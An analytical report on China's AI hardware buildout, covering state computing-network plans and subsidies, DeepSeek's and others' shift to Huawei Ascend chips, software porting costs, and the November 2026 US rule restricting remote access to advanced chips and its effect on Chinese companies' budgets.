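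American enforcement may soon achieve much of what Beijing's ban was meant to do, even among buyers who ignored it. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Chinese data centres that depend on indirect imports through the region could face long delays or have to redesign their projects around domestic chips.

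## The 2 trillion yuan plan for a national computing network, and the subsidies

Restrictions on foreign chips help Huawei only if customers can pay for domestic ones. A state plan to buy domestic chips on a large scale became public in June 2026. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that China intended to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres nationwide. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, was drafting the plan with other government bodies. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, which the government aimed to link into one network by 2028. Local suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips.

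Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change. They expected most of the money to come from sovereign debt and state investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital.

The 80% domestic share is surprisingly lenient given the guidance of November 2025, which limited state-funded projects to domestic AI chips. The two rules are compatible if the 80% covers all the equipment in a data centre and not just its AI chips. Bloomberg's wording allows that reading.

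### What the network is for

央视财经's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026), from the finance channel of China's state broadcaster, compares the network to an electricity grid. A customer would buy computing as needed, and a central system would send each job to whichever data centre had room. Many of these centres are in the north and west, where power is cheap. Inner Mongolia sells renewable electricity for about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and data centres there need no mechanical cooling for nearly ten months a year because the climate is cool, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

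The national network can move whole jobs to idle chips, but it cannot combine distant chips into one large computer, as a SuperPoD does with nearby ones. Data takes up to 20 milliseconds to travel between the eight main computing hubs, according to NDRC figures in 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). Inside CloudMatrix 384, sending data to another server adds less than a microsecond. Splitting one model across several provinces would therefore be too slow for decode.

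Using idle chips could still add a lot of computing power. 央视财经 describes an existing network of more than 30 computing centres, with 200,000 GPU cards, in which utilisation rose from below 50% to full capacity. The network's main site, in Zhengzhou, has more than 60,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is accurate, shared scheduling doubled the usable computing with no new chips and almost no extra spending. But a chip can be busy all day and still run far below its rated speed, so the true gain may be smaller.

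### What the government has adopted since June

Beijing has adopted the network as national policy. A top-level decision in April 2026 made it one of "six networks" of infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes. It is much less clear whether the government has adopted the terms Bloomberg described.

Nine days after Bloomberg's report, the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. On 31 July it gave a larger figure, saying it expected 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The figure is a forecast rather than a budget, and *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that the NDRC was quoting an estimate by unnamed institutions.

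The two accounts of who pays seem to conflict, since Bloomberg's sources expected mostly public money, but they may describe different things. Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC's estimate appears to cover the whole industry. The state controls China Mobile and China Telecom, but they are still enterprises, so "enterprise investment" can include a lot of state money. The government may also have changed its mind about how much to borrow.

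In late August the NDRC was still working out how to finance all six networks, according to Zhao (2026), in *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated*. Three further documents followed in the autumn:

- In September the industry ministry set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030 and called for more work to adapt data centres to domestic chips, according to 凤凰网's *十万卡集群将越来越多！* (2026).
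- In October a national plan for information technology called for faster construction of the computing network, as 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) reported.
- In November three agencies published a detailed plan for the telecommunications network. It calls for the large-scale adoption of advanced chips, writes Ma (2026), in *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*.

Press accounts of these documents mention neither the 2 trillion yuan nor the 80% share. The preference for domestic chips is official, but the report of an 80% quota still depends on Bloomberg's sources.

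### Whether the plan is a sign of escalation

The sum was not new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan over five years in January 2025, when they published guidelines for data infrastructure. That was before Washington blocked the H20. If the figure has stayed the same while China's disadvantage has grown, it is poor evidence that the state is raising its spending in response. (The January figure was for total investment, however, so the public share may have risen even though the headline number did not.)

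An earlier government document, the 算力互联互通行动计划 (an action plan for connecting computing resources), had already set 2028 as the date for linking most of the country's public computing. Beijing does not seem to have brought that date forward. In July the NDRC told localities not to all rush in at once and said costs should stay under control, according to 证券时报's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026).

The capacity target implies a slower growth rate than China's current one. AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 requires growth of only about 40% a year. China added about 1,400 EFLOPS in the year to June and would need to add about 1,700 a year to meet the target. If these figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches about 1 PFLOPS, the 2030 target equals roughly 10 million H100s.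 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce chips with more than twice that capacity in 2026 alone. The target does not look like an attempt to catch up, although Chinese planners often set targets that they expect to beat.

Officials also give an economic reason for the spending, which has little to do with a rival. Xinhua describes the six networks as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. The NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes over the same five years, more than in computing. The investment bank China Securities estimates that the whole programme will cost nearly 50% more than China invested in the same six sectors from 2021 to 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026). The rise in spending on pipes as well as data centres suggests that the programme is an economic stimulus.

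The best evidence on the other side is that the government was preparing the plan while mounting debt was limiting its spending elsewhere, according to Bloomberg. It presumably values the plan highly, though perhaps for jobs and growth as much as for AI.

### Money for chipmakers, power and computing time

The state also lowers the cost of domestic chips in other ways, the largest of which is the national chip investment fund, often called the Big Fund. Reuters reported in May 2024 that its third phase had 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) of capital, with the finance ministry as the largest shareholder. The fund buys stakes in Chinese chip companies and their suppliers. These investments are meant to be recovered, so the subsidy is only the difference between the fund's terms and those a private investor would demand.

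Unlike the 2 trillion yuan plan, the Big Fund has clearly grown. Its first phase raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its second about 204 billion in 2019. The third phase, which followed the American controls of 2022 and 2023, is larger than the first two combined. This could be escalation in response to the controls, but they may only have reinforced an existing industrial policy, since China started the fund eight years before them and the second phase was already larger than the first.

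While Ascend chips are in short supply, extra money for buyers mostly raises prices or changes who gets the chips. Money for factories can eventually increase the supply. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that limits on local chip production could delay the network beyond 2028. If Chinese chips had to provide 80% of the 1,700 EFLOPS that China needs to add each year, their makers would need to supply the equivalent of almost 1.4 million H100s annually. That is about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire 2026 output, although other Chinese companies could supply some of the chips.

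Electricity discounts are more directly tied to the choice of chip. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. A discount of half roughly cancels out Huawei's power disadvantage. The electricity for a unit of arithmetic on CloudMatrix 384 then costs about 1.15 times as much as on Nvidia's GB200 rack at full price.

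The electricity discounts are small compared with the cost of the chips. A CloudMatrix system running all year at 559 kilowatts would use about 1.7 million yuan of electricity at Inner Mongolia's price for renewable power. A discount of half would save about 2,200 yuan ($330) per chip per year. That could persuade an undecided buyer, but it would not make up for a much weaker chip.

Cities also issue computing vouchers, which companies can use to pay part of the cost of renting computing power. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) a year for them, according to 廉 (2026). They are part of a package worth 128 million yuan a year, which also includes 20 million yuan of vouchers for using AI models. A separate 3 billion yuan fund invests in computing, AI and data companies. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, offers computing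 subsidies and rewards for electricity use, and has paid out 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan industrial fund.

| Support | Amount | Recipients | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan in total | Chinese chip companies and their suppliers | The fund receives a stake in the company |
| Provincial electricity discounts | Up to half the bill | Large data centres | They must use Chinese chips |
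| Hohhot computing vouchers | 50 million yuan a year | Companies that rent computing | They must spend the vouchers on computing |
| Hohhot technology fund | 3 billion yuan in total | Computing, AI and data companies | Investment must go to these fields |
| Jiujiang industrial fund | 2 billion yuan in total | Mainly power and computing projects | Investment must support local industry |

Neither account of the city schemes mentions a requirement to use Chinese chips. Without one, vouchers also make time on Nvidia chips cheaper, and they help Huawei only by raising overall demand for computing. Hohhot's vouchers are also tiny, with an annual value one eight-thousandth of the 400 billion yuan a year in the plan Bloomberg reported.

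The state also supports domestic chipmakers through security approvals, which cost it almost nothing. Bloomberg reported that in May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's, passed a government security review, which allows their use in more sensitive industries. Such approval gives domestic suppliers customers that foreign companies may be unable to reach.

### How the totals compare

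The Chinese plan reported by Bloomberg averages about $59 billion a year. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported planned capital spending for that year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, more than twelve times the Chinese plan's annual average, and Amazon's share alone is almost four times that average.

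This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets China's public spending against private spending in America. The NDRC's estimate of 4 trillion yuan, which appears to include private companies, averages about $118 billion a year, or 16% of the American total. These figures are still not fully comparable, because the American companies build data centres worldwide and Amazon's figure also covers its warehouses. Construction and labour are also cheaper in China, so a dollar buys more buildings there, but a dollar spent on Ascend chips buys less computing.

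Private companies account for a large part of Chinese spending. Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to 中国证券报 (2026). At that pace, Tencent would spend about 128 billion yuan ($19 billion) over the year. That is nearly a third of the annual average in the plan Bloomberg reported, but less than a tenth of what Amazon intended to spend.

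Tencent also spent less than it had planned in 2025. Its expenditure grew by only 3%, and its president, Martin Lau, blamed a GPU shortage that had lasted for much of the year. Low Chinese spending, like Huawei's limited sales, therefore partly reflects the chip shortage and is weak evidence that companies are discouraged.

The Chinese totals overlap, so adding them together would count the same money several times.

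| Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | Five years | State-led data centres, without Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies | Bloomberg |
| 4 trillion yuan | 2026–2030 | New direct investment in computing networks, mainly by enterprises | Xinhua |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | Five years | Bloomberg's plan together with related power grid investment | Bloomberg |
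| More than 7 trillion yuan | 2026 | All six networks and related fields | 央视财经 |
| 25 trillion yuan | Five years | All six networks | Zhao |

The 2 trillion yuan is probably part of the 4 trillion, and both are part of the 25 trillion. China Mobile's purchases can appear in both the state plan and a list of Chinese companies' capital spending. Subsidies can also be counted twice. If the Big Fund invests in a chip factory and a state data centre later buys the factory's chips, their price already includes some of the factory's cost. Similarly, a voucher helps a customer pay rent that covers the cost of the data centre. Capital spending on data centres is the best single total to compare with the American figures, because it counts each chip once, when a buyer installs it.

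## DeepSeek's move to Ascend: what switching costs an AI developer

A data centre's capital spending covers its chips, but an Ascend chip is useless until a developer's software runs on it. Most AI software was written for Nvidia chips, so switching also takes engineers' time and causes delays. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 model.

### The failed training run of 2025

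After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) cites three people who said that persistent technical problems made DeepSeek return to Nvidia for training and keep Ascend for running the finished model for users. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. These problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

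In June, The Information had attributed the delay to a shortage of Nvidia's H20 caused by US restrictions and to the DeepSeek chief executive's dissatisfaction with R2's performance, as relayed by TechNode (2025). Both accounts can be true, since a company short of H20s has more reason to try Ascend, and a failed run leaves less time to improve the model. But Olcott and Wu's sources point to official pressure from Beijing as the cause of the lost months, while The Information's point to American controls.

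DeepSeek continued to prepare its models for Chinese hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that V3.1, released that August, used a number format designed for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips". DeepSeek did not name the chips, but a month later Huawei announced the Ascend 950, which supports 8-bit floating-point numbers natively. Before releasing V4 in 2026, DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to tune their software for the model, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. Developers normally give the main chipmakers this access so that a new model runs well at launch.

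### The order for 160,000 chips

In September 2026 several outlets reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) and CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) both credit Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm the story. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, and Huawei had no immediate comment. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) gives a value of $2.56 billion, an estimate taken from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

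The best available evidence on how DeepSeek uses its hardware is *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report. It says DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but had so far relied on Nvidia for training. One source said the company had no current plans to train on the 950DTs either, although Huawei designed and marketed the chip for training. DeepSeek is therefore switching to Ascend to serve its models, not to train them.

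Delivery could take more than a year. Bloomberg's sources expected a shortage of advanced memory and other parts to limit Huawei's 950DT output in 2026 to hundreds of thousands, and other customers were also waiting for chips. The order of 160,000 chips is half of the 320,000 that Huawei could produce that year under Epoch AI's model. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the order would provide about 82,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips drew as much power per chip as CloudMatrix 384, they would need about 230 megawatts, consistent with Bloomberg's description of them as only part of a gigawatt-scale site.

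The order looks more like a purchase by a company short of computing power than an escalation. According to CBINEWS, DeepSeek said a lack of high-end computing power was limiting its V4-Pro service, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs arrived in large numbers. A developer with paying customers waiting has good reason to buy whatever chips it can get.

### Why software written for CUDA is hard to move

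Most developers write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. CUDA gives Nvidia's customers a language for writing kernels, debugging tools and large libraries of ready-made kernels. CANN provides the equivalents for Ascend. A model that uses only common operations may need few changes to run on CANN. But leading developers write many of their own kernels to get more speed from the hardware, and they have to rewrite these for Ascend.

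A rewritten kernel also has to suit a differently organised chip. The 950PR tested in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) has 28 "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and 56 "vector" cores, which do most of the other arithmetic. A good kernel keeps both kinds busy. If the vector work in a step takes twice as long as the matrix work, the cube cores are idle at least half the time.

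Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers of serving software tuned it for CUDA for years, and that adapting it to Ascend was slow and brought little return. Some of that work still falls on users. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.1*, a guide to running the model on Ascend with a popular open-source program, uses a specially converted 8-bit copy of the model. It also describes a scheduling option that can raise output but may delay the first token.

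Poor software makes a model more expensive to run, even when it works. SemiAnalysis used its public benchmark, InferenceX, to track V4's performance on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD systems for 43 days after the model's release, and advertises a hundredfold improvement in 26 days on at least one of them. The hardware did not change in that time, so nearly all of the gain must have come from software and settings.

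Chip failures and numerical errors do more damage in training than in serving. A service can divide its users among many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others take over its requests. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop them all until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. A slightly inaccurate kernel might change a few words of an answer in serving, but in training the error affects every later update and can eventually ruin the run.

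Slow links between chips also lengthen training. Suppose each training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic, then 2 seconds in which the chips only exchange data. The chips are calculating 80% of the time. If the links are half as fast, the exchange takes 4 seconds and the share falls to 67%. SemiWiki's summary of the R2 report, *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, lists slower links among Ascend's weaknesses, along with poor stability and inferior software. Huawei launched CloudMatrix 384 only in March 2025, so DeepSeek may have made its attempt on older servers with much slower connections.

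### What the 950 changes, and what is now open

The 950 removes some of this work. A developer can use 8-bit floating-point models directly, whereas Huawei's engineers had to convert R1 to 8-bit integers for the 910C. In his 2025 speech, Eric Xu also described a new way of programming the vector cores. Older Ascends apply one instruction to a long block of data. The 950 can also run many small threads that each handle their own piece of the data, as Nvidia's chips do, and it can read memory in units of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes help when a program's data is scattered around memory.

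The 950 also brings a new complication because it comes in many versions. Shan and Patel found differences in the number of cores, the amount of cache and the height of the memory stack. Only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as separate models. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. A program tuned for one version of the 950 may run badly on another. On the chip Shan and Patel tested, a memory read took 182 nanoseconds when they divided the work into 56 pieces, one for each vector core, but 391 nanoseconds with 64 pieces, apparently because the last eight had to wait for a second round.

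Huawei has tried to make the platform easier for outsiders to adopt. It announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, and it contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM that lets it work with different makers' chips. DeepSeek has since published much of its own Ascend software. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for six tools, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, and DeepEP, which moves data between a model's experts. The six also include TileLang, a language in which programmers describe operations on blocks of data and leave much of the chip-specific detail to a compiler.

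DeepSeek then open-sourced DeepInfer, the system that runs its own services, on 20 October, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Ascend in production.

Rewriting software for Ascend costs about the same however many chips a developer runs, so the cost per chip is higher for smaller developers. A company with 1,000 chips would pay 160 times as much per chip as DeepSeek would across its whole order. Smaller developers can now avoid much of that expense by starting from DeepSeek's published code.

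### Models trained on Chinese chips

Some developers have since trained models on Ascend chips, which DeepSeek could not do in 2025. The fullest example is Xing4.1-Preview, which the state-controlled operator China Telecom released in early December 2026. It has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained it entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, a Chinese alternative to PyTorch. The company also broadcast the training system's live status for three days in late November.

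Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adapted the model to the chip, which has strong overall arithmetic performance but relatively weak vector cores. Together with improvements to the training system, these changes raised throughput by 15% to 30%. To get good performance after switching to Ascend, a developer may therefore have to give up a model design that suits Nvidia's chips better.

The result is real progress, but training Xing4.1 required fairly little computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so 10 trillion tokens would require about 10²⁴ operations. At 30% of their rated speed, 8,192 910Cs could do that in about six days. China Telecom's actual run may have taken much longer, but each token needed less than half as much arithmetic as in R1's training.

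Chi and Xu describe two other cases. The delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 in June on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. ByteDance completed pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, and regards the work as experience for larger runs. Both cases are evidence that Chinese hardware can train models at scale, but the article does not identify the chips, which may not be Ascend.

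### Serving results from DeepSeek and MiniMax

DeepSeek's serving figures come from its own commercial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes a two-hour sample of V4.1 Flash running on Ascend 950s. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the users received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each then received about 138 tokens a second.

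Most of the input had already been processed and stored, which explains much of the short wait of 277 milliseconds. That figure therefore does not measure how fast an Ascend processes new text. At the prefill speed Huawei measured for R1 on CloudMatrix, 16 chips would take about 1.1 seconds to process 98,000 new tokens. This is only a rough guide, because V4.1 Flash is a different model on a newer chip.

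DeepSeek also calculated that each Ascend card earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices (叶, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). In October it had reported $38 an hour for each GPU, also at off-peak prices (ServerNews, *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, 2026). If the GPU was one of Nvidia's and the two services were similar, an Ascend card earned 46% as much. That would be respectable, since the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B300. But the model, the prices and the share of cached input could all have differed.

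MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published figures for its M4 model in December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token, and runs on both Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, according to 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026). Xinhua reports that each 950DT produced 1,589 tokens a second during decode while giving every user 100 a second, which works out to about 16 users per chip.

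Xinhua adds that this throughput is three times that of Kimi-K3.1, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on Nvidia's GB300. *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) gives a more modest version of MiniMax's claim, that M4 on the 950DT only matches rival models on the GB300. Both comparisons change the model as well as the chip, so they cannot show which chip is better.

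M4's design probably accounts for most of its advantage. When a model generates a token, it normally reads stored data about all the earlier ones, which takes up a lot of memory and bandwidth. M4 uses only about 0.2% of that data at a time, according to Chi and Xu, and MiniMax moves some of the data from scarce HBM to ordinary solid-state drives. If memory bandwidth limits the speed of token generation, the GB300 should be about twice as fast as the 950DT on the same model. A threefold lead for M4 would then mean that its design and software get about six times as many tokens from each unit of bandwidth, and Nvidia's customers could use M4 too.

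The GB300's much greater arithmetic performance helps less here, because 1,589 tokens a second require only about 0.21 PFLOPS, at roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. That is a fifth of the 950DT's 8-bit rating.

Fast decode can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the developer uses their scores to update it. Generating the answers is the same kind of work as serving users, so a company can do it on Ascend and make the updates on Nvidia chips. Xinhua says M4's throughput lets MiniMax do more of this training cheaply. DeepSeek's 950DTs could help train its future models in the same way, even if the company never runs a complete training job on them.

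### Whether forced use improves the software

These results bear on the argument that making developers use domestic chips could improve the chips. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia benefits from its most demanding customers, AI companies that push the hardware to its limits and find faults in kernels, compilers and communication between chips. Nvidia fixes the faults and uses what it learns to design the next chip. Export controls and scarcity could create the same cycle for Huawei. Huawei's cycle might be faster, because Chinese developers publish more of their work and may share more about their models' designs.

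The change since R2 gives this argument some support. China Telecom completed its training run on the 910C, which Huawei was already making in 2025, so the improvement must have come from software, networking and engineers' experience. However, China Telecom worked closely with Huawei, and its model may have been much easier to train than R2. The tools DeepSeek has released for free are clearer evidence, because they solve problems it hit while running a large service. DeepSeek will also help Huawei define future SuperPoDs, according to CBINEWS.

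Shan and Patel are the most optimistic. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI thinks the cycle has barely begun, that CANN is still years behind CUDA, and that Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. They disagree partly about what the software needs to do. Shan and Patel analyse a model that DeepSeek serves at scale, and Ascend is now a practical choice for that work. DeepSeek's decision not to train on its 950DTs is better evidence of how Ascend handles the hardest work, because the company knows the platform well and would gain a lot from using one kind of chip for everything.

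Other developers' purchases fit Epoch AI's view. ByteDance and Tencent bought H200s when Beijing allowed it, and DeepSeek was among the companies due for approval. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That support may be meant for foreign users, but it makes it easier for DeepSeek to move work back to Nvidia.

The cycle may also help Huawei less than it helps Chinese chipmakers as a group. Tools that help developers leave CUDA also help them leave CANN. M4 already runs on Alibaba's chips, and Chi and Xu report that FlagOS, an open software layer from a Beijing research institute, can adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day. That would suit a government that wants independence from Nvidia, but Huawei would lack the hold over developers that CUDA gives Nvidia.

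Official pressure has a mixed record. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend before the R2 failure, after which it went back to Nvidia for training. Its later progress was in serving models, where it was short of computing power and Ascends were among the few chips it could hope to buy in quantity. Scarcity may therefore have done more to improve Huawei's software than official pressure did. A stronger test would be whether a leading Chinese developer trains its best model on Ascend when it could also get enough H200s.

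## The November 2026 US rule and Chinese companies' 2027 budgets

Chinese developers who did not want to train on Ascend could instead rent Nvidia chips abroad. A foreign company bought the chips and installed them in a data centre, usually in Southeast Asia. The Chinese customer sent its code and data there over the internet and downloaded the finished model. Distance matters little in training, because no user is waiting for an answer.

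US law treated buying advanced chips differently from renting them. A seller needed a licence to supply the chips to a Chinese-headquartered company in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, repeated this rule in guidance that May. But the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer therefore could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent thousands of them in another company's data centre there.

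ServerNews, relaying the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at 880,000. The comparison is loose because the first figure is capacity in use and the second is a year's production, but renting was clearly a major source of computing. It also mattered for the most advanced models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

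By early November customers could see that this option might disappear. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia's sales staff had told data-centre operators to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*). On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were asking operators to reserve capacity before Washington tightened its rules (cited in Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Huawei had done much the same with foreign memory in December 2024.

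### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case.

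"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so about 750 H100s reach the limit. Leading developers use far more than that. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 Nvidia chips.

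An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster among several buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that sites count together if they are networked to share work as one system. Unconnected sites could each stay below the limit, and a few hundred chips are enough to serve a large model, as Huawei showed with R1. Training one model across them is much less practical, so the rule restricts training more than serving.

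Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba and ByteDance may therefore still be able to use rented chips to recommend products and videos to users.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US. Nvidia servers have reached China indirectly through several of these countries.

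How strictly Washington will enforce these restrictions is uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, and the Commerce Department had delayed for a year because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared a trade dispute with China, according to reports collected in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of diverting chips to China.

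The rule's timing makes it unusually useful for testing escalation, because a scandal seems to have hastened it and nothing suggests that a change in Chinese spending did. If Chinese budgets changed soon afterwards, the rule more likely caused the change than resulted from it.

### Chinese designers lose TSMC and Samsung

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. An earlier US rule requires foundries (factories that make other companies' chips) to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. According to an April notice in the Federal Register (2026), overcoming this presumption depends on US approval of the chip's designer or packaging company, or on the designer meeting set criteria. The November rule removes some of these options for Chinese designers.

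TSMC could previously check a Chinese design's computing power and conclude that it fell outside the controls, but it can no longer do so for the affected customers. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said TSMC had told staff to halt orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not for chips with HBM or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips need 7 nanometres or less. Another source said some Chinese designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November.

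Samsung has also paused some shipments. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rule change affects more than AI chips, because chipmakers have lost an exemption for processors designed for other uses, such as phones.

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so this part of the rule mainly hurts its Chinese competitors. Some of them may now turn to SMIC, where they would compete with Huawei for advanced wafers. The rule could increase demand for Ascend chips while making them harder to produce.

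### What Reuters reported on 2 December

Two weeks after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that three of China's largest technology companies were revising their plans, in an article carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Two sources said the company might move up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers. If it lost access to Nvidia altogether, it would move most of the money.

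Alibaba, which had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, is also redirecting part of its budget, and so is ByteDance. None of the three had settled on an amount, because they were waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule.

Huawei will not receive all of this money. One source expected Huawei to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier, but Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs, while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. The foundry restrictions may affect in-house designs, among others, so some of the money could go to chips that have just become harder to make.

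The same report contains evidence of a slowdown. Three sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to grow more slowly, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall below its 2026 level. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and its capital spending along with it. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

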